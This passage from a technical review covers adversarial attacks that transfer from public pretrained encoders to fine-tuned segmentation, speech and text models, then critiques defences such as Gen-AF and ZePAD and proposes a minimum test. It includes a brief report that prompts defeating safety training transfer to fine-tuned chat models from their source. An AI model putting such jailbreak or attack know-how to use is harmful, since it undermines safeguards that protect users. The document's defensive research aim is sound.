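Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels that the model marks as an organ, and B is the correct set. The score is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for no overlap. For shadows, the measure was the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates on shadow pixels and on all other pixels, so random guessing scores 50%. For camouflaged objects, one measure was the mean absolute difference between the predicted and correct masks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

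| Target | Measure | No attack | Iterative FGSM with momentum | Xia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | Dice score | 81.9% | 40.8% | 5.2% |
| Shadows | Balanced error | 1.4% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Camouflaged objects | Mean absolute error | 0.025 | 0.214 | 0.248 |

The CT model became useless under the strongest attack. The shadow model's error rose almost ninefold, but it still labelled about seven in eight pixels correctly, so whether the attack succeeded depends on what the owner uses the masks for. Mean absolute error can also be tiny when an attack makes the model miss an object completely, because the error then equals the object's share of the picture. A tester should therefore also choose a threshold in advance, such as a Dice score of 50%, and report how many images fall below it.

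The new attack modifies the basic one in two ways. It starts from a universal pattern computed on 20,000 everyday images, and it adds randomly weighted changes in the middle layers' features to the change in the final features. Xia and colleagues designed the random part to imitate the unknown effect of fine-tuning on the gradients. On CT scans, the random part alone cut the Dice score to 6.3%, while the universal pattern alone cut it to 37.5%. Part of the gain may come from attacking several layers at once, since Zheng and colleagues found that the weakest layer of a vision transformer is often not the last.

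The basic attack did nearly as well as the new one on images of camouflaged objects, which resemble SAM's training images, but much worse than the new one on CT scans. This fits the pattern among classifiers, where models fine-tuned for tasks close to the source's were more vulnerable. However, the CT model used LoRA on SAM's smallest encoder and the other fine-tuned models used adapters on its largest, so the task is not the only difference.

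In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to more tasks, with encoders that were unchanged, adapter-tuned or fully fine-tuned. Their attack searches for a region of harmful images rather than a single one, and pulls the features towards the average of 40 SAM training images. It cut the share of roads that a mapping model found in satellite images from 67.9% to 20.0%, and raised the balanced error in shadow detection from 1.0% to 13.2%.

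An older attack on all of SAM, including the decoder, raised the shadow error only to 1.43%. Xia and colleagues report the same figure for a shadow model that was not attacked, so the increase is no larger than the difference between the two laboratories' baselines. Wang and colleagues' ordinary white-box attack similarly failed against classifiers with new heads.

Neither SAM study's main comparison includes an attack from an unrelated encoder or random noise of the same size. A partial control would be easy to add, because SAM comes in three sizes whose encoders are too different to share weights. Xia and colleagues tested transfer between sizes on the public models. The basic attack, computed on the smallest SAM, cut that model's average precision to 1.2% and the largest SAM's to 24.2%. Attacking each fine-tuned model from all three sizes would show whether attacks computed on its own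 source have a similar advantage.

More recent work on SAM does not settle this question. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that a perturbation computed on SAM3 also works well on its successor, SAM3.1, but both models do the same task. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) describes a small trial on an online SAM service. The service resisted transferred attacks better than the public models did, perhaps because it processes uploaded images before segmenting them.

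### Speech recognisers

The usual measure for speech is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "stop at the next light" and the recogniser writes "stop the next flight now", it has made three errors on a five-word sentence, so the rate is 60%. Added words can push the rate above 100%.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) tests attacks meant to make speech recognisers output a sentence the attacker chose. The targeted success rate is 100% minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero. If the attacker wants "open the front door" and the recogniser outputs "open a front door", the rate is 75% because one of the four words is wrong. The untargeted success rate is the word error rate measured against what the speaker said,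 capped at 100%.

The budget was a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

At 30 decibels, the added noise has a thousandth of the recording's power.

Most of the speech recognisers had learned from unlabelled recordings before they were fine-tuned on transcribed speech. Olivier and colleagues crafted 85 adversarial recordings on two such models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, used a third model to choose the best version of each recording, and tested the results on 12 other models.

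| Targets | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six self-supervised models, similar pre-training recordings | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two self-supervised models, other or broader recordings | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pre-training | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The attack thus garbled most transcripts whatever the pre-training, but the attacker could dictate the words only to self-supervised models.

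To check that pre-training was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 models from scratch. One had a word error rate of 11.3% on unattacked speech, almost the same as the 11.1% of a pre-trained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech. They measured targeted success by characters instead of words. Attacks from a larger pre-trained model reached 43% on the pre-trained model and 11% on the one trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20% by this measure, so 11% amounts to failure.

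They conclude that such attacks transfer only when both source and target have had self-supervised pre-training. Their results support this well for the models they tested, but it might not hold for better-trained ones. Their large model trained from scratch had an error rate of 9.1%, while Wav2Vec2's developers had reached 3.0% without pre-training.

None of the 12 targets started from the same weights as the two main sources, so the main result concerns similar pre-training rather than inherited weights. The paper's appendix tests inherited weights more directly, using several recognisers fine-tuned from the same Wav2Vec2 Base weights on different amounts of transcribed speech. Olivier and colleagues don't count attacks between these recognisers as transfer, but an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the public model would be making this kind of attack. The table gives targeted success, measured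 by characters, for targets that were all trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed speech.

| Source's transcribed speech | Target from the same weights | Data2Vec Base | Wav2Vec2 Large | Wav2Vec2 Base from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 81% | 18% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 hours | 64% | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 53% | 8% | 8% | 4% |

Data2Vec Base has the same size and pre-training recordings as the target in the second column and nearly the same architecture, but it was pre-trained with a different method. An attacker with one hour of transcribed speech gets more than half the characters right on the model with shared weights, but does no better than chance on Data2Vec. Testing a second Wav2Vec2 Base, pre-trained from a different random initialization, would show how much of this gap comes from the pre-training method.

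Measured transfer also depends on the attacker's target. Olivier and colleagues trained five small speech recognisers from different random starts and tried only to make each transcript begin with "But". The attack transferred 18% of the time on average, whereas earlier researchers had found no transfer between such models when they targeted a whole sentence. Models can therefore share weaknesses even when a demanding targeted attack never transfers between them.

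In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built models for nine speech tasks on frozen wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders. To compare sources directly, they ran a feature-space attack on each model from its own encoder and from the other one. The table shows error rates for four of the tasks, averaged over the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT targets.

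| Task | Own encoder | Other encoder | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate) | 23.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Keywords | 35.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Speaker's intent | 37.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Emotion | 21.2% | 10.8% | 2.7% |

The models made no errors on these recordings without an attack, and the random noise was about as loud as the adversarial noise. As in the four-way comparison of models A and B, general differences between the two encoders cancel out. But the experiment covers only frozen encoders, which are the easiest case for the attacker.

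More fine-tuning does not seem to remove the weakness. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two public speech recognisers on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. As the training data grew from 30 to 1,000 hours, the word error rate under attacks built on the public model fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Across four public models and three languages, such attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, using noise with no more than about a five-hundredth of the speech's power.

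Nafez and colleagues' main results include no attack from an unrelated model, and other work from 2026 gives mixed hints about how well such an attack would work. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), Whisper, one of the public models they used, largely resisted attacks crafted on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. But *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that a large Whisper model had a word error rate of 52.96% under attacks crafted on a much smaller one. Models of such different sizes can't have the same weights, so some of the transfer between Whisper models must have a cause other than shared weights.

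### Text classifiers

An attacker can brighten a pixel by a few steps but can't make a similarly small change to a word. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change them, but the new list usually doesn't match any real word. Attacks on text therefore swap whole words, alter their spelling or rephrase the sentence, and ε has no direct equivalent.

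Swapping a word can also change the correct label. If an attack replaces "good" with "passable" in a film review, a classifier that stops labeling the review positive may be right. A tester should report how many words the attack changed and have people check that the original label still applies.

Text attacks can transfer well between models with no weights in common, so a control is essential. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports success rates above 80% for examples swapped between BERT and a small convolutional network. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases computed on an older kind of network lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) found only moderate transfer. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*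 (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) identifies a set of models whose adversarial examples fooled almost all the others, and attributes such examples partly to biases in the training data.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each pair consisted of a source and a version fine-tuned from it. With six attacks and four sets of reviews, 78.57% of the texts that beat the source also beat the fine-tuned model, compared with 58.24% for unselected texts. (The introduction gives 71.3% for the first figure.)

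This is weak evidence of inheritance. A text that is easy to attack on one model may be easy to attack on any model, and Qin and colleagues didn't test the same texts on an unrelated classifier. It is also unclear from their description whether they sent the finished adversarial text to the fine-tuned model or attacked the original text again. The film reviews were also unsuitable for one of the classifiers, which sorts company statements by environmental, social and governance topics and so has no correct label for a film review.

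*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares BERT classifiers with and without an earlier round of fine-tuning on another dataset. In one case, the success rate of a direct attack was 25.4% without the earlier round and either 19.0% or 33.0% with it, depending on the earlier dataset. The experiment has a proper baseline and shows that a model's history affects its robustness, but it does not test whether attacks made on the source model transfer to the fine-tuned one.

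Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts that defeat safety training transfer to a fine-tuned conversational language model significantly better from its own pre-trained source than from unrelated models.

### Which designs can show inheritance

The strength of the evidence depends more on the comparison than on the success rate.

| Study | Targets | Comparison with an unrelated model | Equal-sized random noise |
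|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Segmentation | None for the fine-tuned models | No |
| Qin and colleagues | Segmentation | None | No |
| Olivier and colleagues | Speech | Targets with other weights or no pre-training | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Speech | Each target attacked from both encoders | Yes |
| Nafez and colleagues | Speech | None in the main results | No |
| Qin and colleagues | Text classification | None, only unselected texts | No |

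Among the three areas, only speech has experiments that separate the effect of a shared source model from general fragility. Wu and colleagues have the cleanest design, and Olivier and colleagues extend it to retrained encoders in their appendix. The segmentation studies show that an attacker with the public SAM can do serious damage, which is enough for an owner deciding whether to worry, but they don't show that the damage depends on inherited weights.

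A tester could fill the gap for text classifiers by applying Wu and colleagues' design to two unrelated public encoders, both fine-tuned on the same reviews.

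## Testing a defence against attacks from the source model

A developer who fine-tunes a public model can defend it against attacks computed on the public weights by making it less sensitive to small input changes in general, or by making it less like the public model. Either can defeat those attacks, so a test that uses only them can't show which kind of defence is at work. The distinction matters because a model that is only less like its source may still be vulnerable if the attacker finds another model that resembles it more closely.

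Chin and colleagues' defence, Renofeation, reduces the new model's resemblance to the public model. It starts from random weights and trains the new model to imitate the public model's features, randomly dropping some of them so that the new model is less likely to copy the fragile ones. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) proposes keeping only the source weights that are relevant to the new task. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) leaves the public model unchanged and puts a filter in front of it. The filter is a network that compresses and rebuilds each image, and it is trained to cope with adversarial changes.

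Simpler defences have worked poorly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tested several on a traffic-sign classifier. They applied 19 kinds of image processing, such as blurring and compression. Even at full strength, each still let AdvEncoder, a universal attack computed on the public encoder, change more than 40% of the classifier's answers. Deleting weights barely weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy on unattacked images had dropped by nearly 30%.

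### Adversarial training at each stage

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model less sensitive. It replaces each training image with the worst version the developer can find within the budget:

minimise over the weights θ the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For each batch, the developer runs PGD on the current model, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

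Adversarial training can take place during pre-training, fine-tuning or both, but most owners control only the fine-tuning. To use it in pre-training, they have to find a public encoder that someone else trained this way. Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared the options on ResNet-18 models pre-trained on ImageNet. They also tested a combination of their own, which starts from an adversarially pre-trained encoder and fine-tunes it on ordinary images with a penalty on steep features:

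classification loss + 500·average of max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The maximum is over altered images x′ within the budget. The penalty is large when a small change to the image changes the encoder's features a lot. The table gives ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack for two of the seven datasets.

| Adversarial training | Pets, no attack | Pets, attacked | CIFAR10, no attack | CIFAR10, attacked |
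|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 15.7% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| In pre-training | 86.0% | 75.4% | 95.8% | 66.1% |
| In fine-tuning | 40.3% | 31.6% | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| In both | 71.5% | 64.5% | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| In pre-training, with the steepness penalty in fine-tuning | 86.5% | 77.7% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

The adversarially pre-trained encoder accounts for nearly all the improvement on Pets, where the penalty adds about two points. On CIFAR10, the penalty adds more than 22 points. Using adversarial training only during fine-tuning more than halved ordinary accuracy on Pets, so it may not be a workable substitute for an adversarially pre-trained encoder when the owner has few images.

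The penalty was not always the best defence. Adversarial training at both stages gave higher accuracy under attack on Cars (59.0%, compared with 53.5% with the penalty) and Food (58.5%, compared with 47.9%). On Cars, the penalised model's accuracy without an attack was also 16 points lower than the undefended model's.

All these figures are for direct attacks, computed on the finished model with ten steps of PGD. Zhang, Sang and colleagues did not test the defended models against attacks computed on the public encoder. A model that withstands the strongest possible direct attack also withstands any transferred attack with the same budget, but ten-step PGD is not the strongest. Some of their undefended models did far worse under AutoAttack, which they didn't run on the defended ones. Their attack budget was also tiny, probably half an intensity step per pixel, and tests of transferred attacks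 often allow 20 times as much.

### Gen-AF

Zhou and colleagues built Gen-AF, a two-stage defence specifically against attacks from a public encoder. Zhou also led the work on AdvEncoder.

In the first stage, the developer trains the encoder and head on adversarial images, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head. The lower rate is meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pre-training. An extra term in the loss compares the distances between images in feature space before and after the attack, to encourage images that start close together to stay close.

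In the second stage, the developer slightly changes the weights of one layer at a time and records how much the loss on adversarial images rises. The developer then trains the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness further on ordinary images, keeping the rest fixed. This recovers some accuracy on ordinary images.

Accuracy depends heavily on the learning rates. In a test on STL10, the first stage reached 77.84% ordinary accuracy with the chosen rates, but 24.51% when the encoder's rate was 100 times higher. Poorly chosen rates may also explain why the standard methods in the comparison did so badly. One form of adversarial training reached only 13.72% on STL10, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

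Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF against five universal attacks, including Ban and Dong's attack and AdvEncoder, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They tested each attack with ten kinds of self-supervised encoder, two pre-training datasets and six tasks, giving 600 combinations in all. They also tried AdvEncoder patterns made on encoders other than the one the target was fine-tuned from.

However, they published no attack computed on a defended model. This gap matters because, in the printed algorithm, the developer creates the adversarial training images only once, before the encoder starts to change. Ordinary adversarial training keeps making new ones as the weights change. A model trained on a fixed set may learn to resist the perturbations in that set but remain vulnerable to new ones.

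### Three encoders and a vote

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (February 2026) presents ZePAD, a defence designed to avoid any loss of ordinary accuracy. ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own head. The developer fine-tunes two public encoders, pre-trained with different self-supervised methods, on adversarial images and trains the third on the task's own unaltered images.

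The three models then vote. If m is the highest probability that a model gives to any label, its vote has a weight proportional to

c = m·e^{3(m − 0.5)}

For example, models with top probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 get about 70%, 19% and 12% of the vote. The idea is that a network is more confident about inputs like those it trained on, so the third model should dominate on ordinary images and the other two on adversarial ones. The formula made little difference in a test on CIFAR10 with five encoders, where it gave 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a simple average.

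The next table compares the two defences against AdvEncoder at 10/255, on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. The Gen-AF figures are averages over ten encoders, calculated from the published results, and the ZePAD figures are averages over eleven. The first column gives the undefended accuracy reported in each paper, Gen-AF's first.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Gen-AF, no attack | ZePAD, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Gen-AF, attacked | ZePAD, attacked |
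|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93%, 93% | 85% | 94% | 22% | 74% | 78% |
| STL10 | 82%, 83% | 79% | 83% | 52% | 67% | 73% |
| Animals | 80%, 89% | 91% | 98% | 54% | 86% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | 95%, 79% | 100% | 95% | 17% | 94% | 75% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 57%, 63% | 81% | 73% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| House numbers | 93%, 66% | 86% | 95% | 13% | 77% | 87% |

Both defences greatly improve accuracy under this attack. ZePAD does better on four tasks and Gen-AF on the other two. ZePAD's developers conclude that their method is better, but they base this on a comparison on STL10 alone.

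The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to judge because the two papers report different baseline results. On house numbers, Gen-AF is about seven points less accurate than one baseline and 20 points more accurate than the other. ZePAD's apparent gain of 28 points on the same task probably comes from its third encoder, which was trained on house numbers, whereas the undefended model relied on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10. A fully fine-tuned model would be a fairer baseline. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed where the public encoder already suited the task, as with CIFAR10 and STL10, which still supports the claim that the defence reduces accuracy only slightly.

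ZePAD's developers also write that Gen-AF reduced ordinary accuracy on STL10 from 81.99% to 68.69%, but these figures come from two different encoders. In the original results, Gen-AF raised accuracy from 81.99% to 82.14% for the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 and from 62.81% to 68.69% for the one pre-trained on ImageNet.

An owner can reuse ZePAD's two adversarially tuned encoders for other tasks, but with less protection. Encoders tuned on CIFAR10 averaged 59% accuracy on attacked images of house numbers, compared with 87% for encoders tuned on house numbers. On CIFAR10, average accuracy under attack for five encoders fell from 79% to 58% when the perturbation budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255. ZePAD takes about a third longer to classify images than a single encoder and uses more than twice the memory.

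### Robust models as sources

An adversarially trained encoder may protect the models built on it but help attackers against other models. *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, reports adversarial training of 36 architectures on ImageNet. Of these, the transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, with an attack budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

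| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained sources had a modest advantage over ordinary ones against ordinary targets, and a much larger one against adversarially trained targets. A developer who tested an adversarially trained model only with attacks from ordinary sources would find that it kept about three-quarters of its accuracy, while attacks from adversarially trained sources left it with a fifth.

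The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models rely less on fine texture and more on visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs. Different robust models therefore depend on similar features, so a change that disrupts those features in one model also disrupts them in others. The paper bases this explanation on a visual comparison of a few models.

The size of the perturbations probably exaggerates the effect. The developers trained the robust models against changes of up to two intensity steps, then attacked them with changes of up to 16. At five steps, a direct PGD attack already cut every robust model's accuracy to below 13%. Repeating the transfer test at two steps would show whether robust sources are still more dangerous within the range used in training.

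The robust source's advantage also disappeared for some closely related pairs. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks from the robust DenseNet121 cut it to 12.0%. None of the targets inherited weights from a source, but a fine-tuned model does, so it is even more closely related to its source than these models are to each other. For an ordinary fine-tuned model, the ordinary public encoder may therefore still be the most dangerous source.

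These results don't mean that developers should keep robust encoders private. Zheng and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from a robust encoder are much harder to attack through it. Releasing such an encoder can therefore help its users, but it can also give attackers a better source for attacks on other robust models. Before release, the developer should measure how well the encoder resists attacks and how well attacks made on it work on other models, including robust ones.

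### How a test goes wrong

Many tests give the attacker too little information. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and it often succeeds where a standard attack fails. Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break published defences.

ZePAD's "white-box" test falls short of this standard because the attacker has both public encoders but not the third encoder or the voting rule. Even so, accuracy on the 20 ImageNet classes averaged 52% under attack, and was 31% for one pair of encoders. An attacker with full access could exploit the vote. Suppose the third model, which was never trained on adversarial images, is 99% sure of a wrong label, while the other two each give the right label 60%. The third model then gets about 73% of the vote, and the wrong label wins. The third model's owner can and should run this attack, even though an outside attacker can't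 easily see that model.

Testing with only one source causes a different error, because a defence that stops one combination of source and attack may fail against another. *PubDef* (2023) assumes an attacker who can use any public model trained for the same task but cannot query the target. Under that assumption, the tester has to consider every combination, so four sources and three attacks make 12 tests.

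A defended model may also resist an attack only because it has become less similar to the source model used in the test. In ZePAD's experiments, accuracy on attacked animal photographs was 35% with one public encoder and no defence. Adding the other two encoders without adversarial training raised it to 59%, and adversarial training then raised it to 75%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding encoders that the attack had not used.

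In another experiment, the developers replaced both public encoders with versions of CLIP and tested the system with attacks made for five smaller encoders. Accuracy on attacked STL10 images averaged 92%. But the system apparently no longer contained the encoders the attacks were made for, so the result is little evidence of how well it would resist attacks made using CLIP.

Comparing several attacks on the same model can expose this error. The figures below are invented and show, for each attack, the share of images that the model classifies correctly without the attack but gets wrong under it. A "defended copy" is a second model that the attacker fine-tunes from the same public encoder with the same defence.

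| Target | Attack from the public encoder | Attack from a defended copy | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 58% | 98% |
| Defence A | 10% | 52% | 97% |
| Defence B | 10% | 18% | 30% |

The two defences look equally good in a test that uses only the public encoder. Defence A has moved the model away from its source but left it just as fragile, and an attacker who copies the defence regains most of the lost success. Defence B has made the model less sensitive to perturbations. Defence A still stops an attacker who doesn't know about it, but publishing the method would remove much of that protection.

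### A minimum test

A developer can avoid these errors with a fairly small set of experiments:

1. Fine-tune an undefended model from the same encoder, using the same data and updating the same layers. Train both versions several times and compare their ordinary accuracy.
2. Attack both versions from the public encoder with a universal perturbation and a per-image attack such as Downstream Transfer Attack. The main tests of Gen-AF and ZePAD used only universal attacks, which often do less damage. Include at least one budget larger than the one used in training.
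3. Fine-tune a copy from the same public encoder with the same defence, but with a different random seed and, if possible, different images. Use it as a source.
4. Repeat the attacks from an unrelated ordinary encoder and from an adversarially trained one. If the results include a best-of-pool rate, use the same pool for both versions.
5. Attack the complete defended system directly, including any filter or vote. Add the transferred examples to this attack, so that it can't do worse than they do.
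6. Apply random noise of the same size to check that the attacks do more than damage the image.

If a particular wrong answer would be especially harmful, the developer should also test the defence against a targeted attack, which tries to produce that answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* describes one designed to survive both fine-tuning and common defences. The attacks on Gen-AF and ZePAD were designed only to cause errors of any kind.

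Making the defended copy is the step developers are most likely to skip, but it need not take long. Zhou and colleagues report that Gen-AF took 20.9 seconds per pass through STL10, so its 50 passes would take about 17 minutes.
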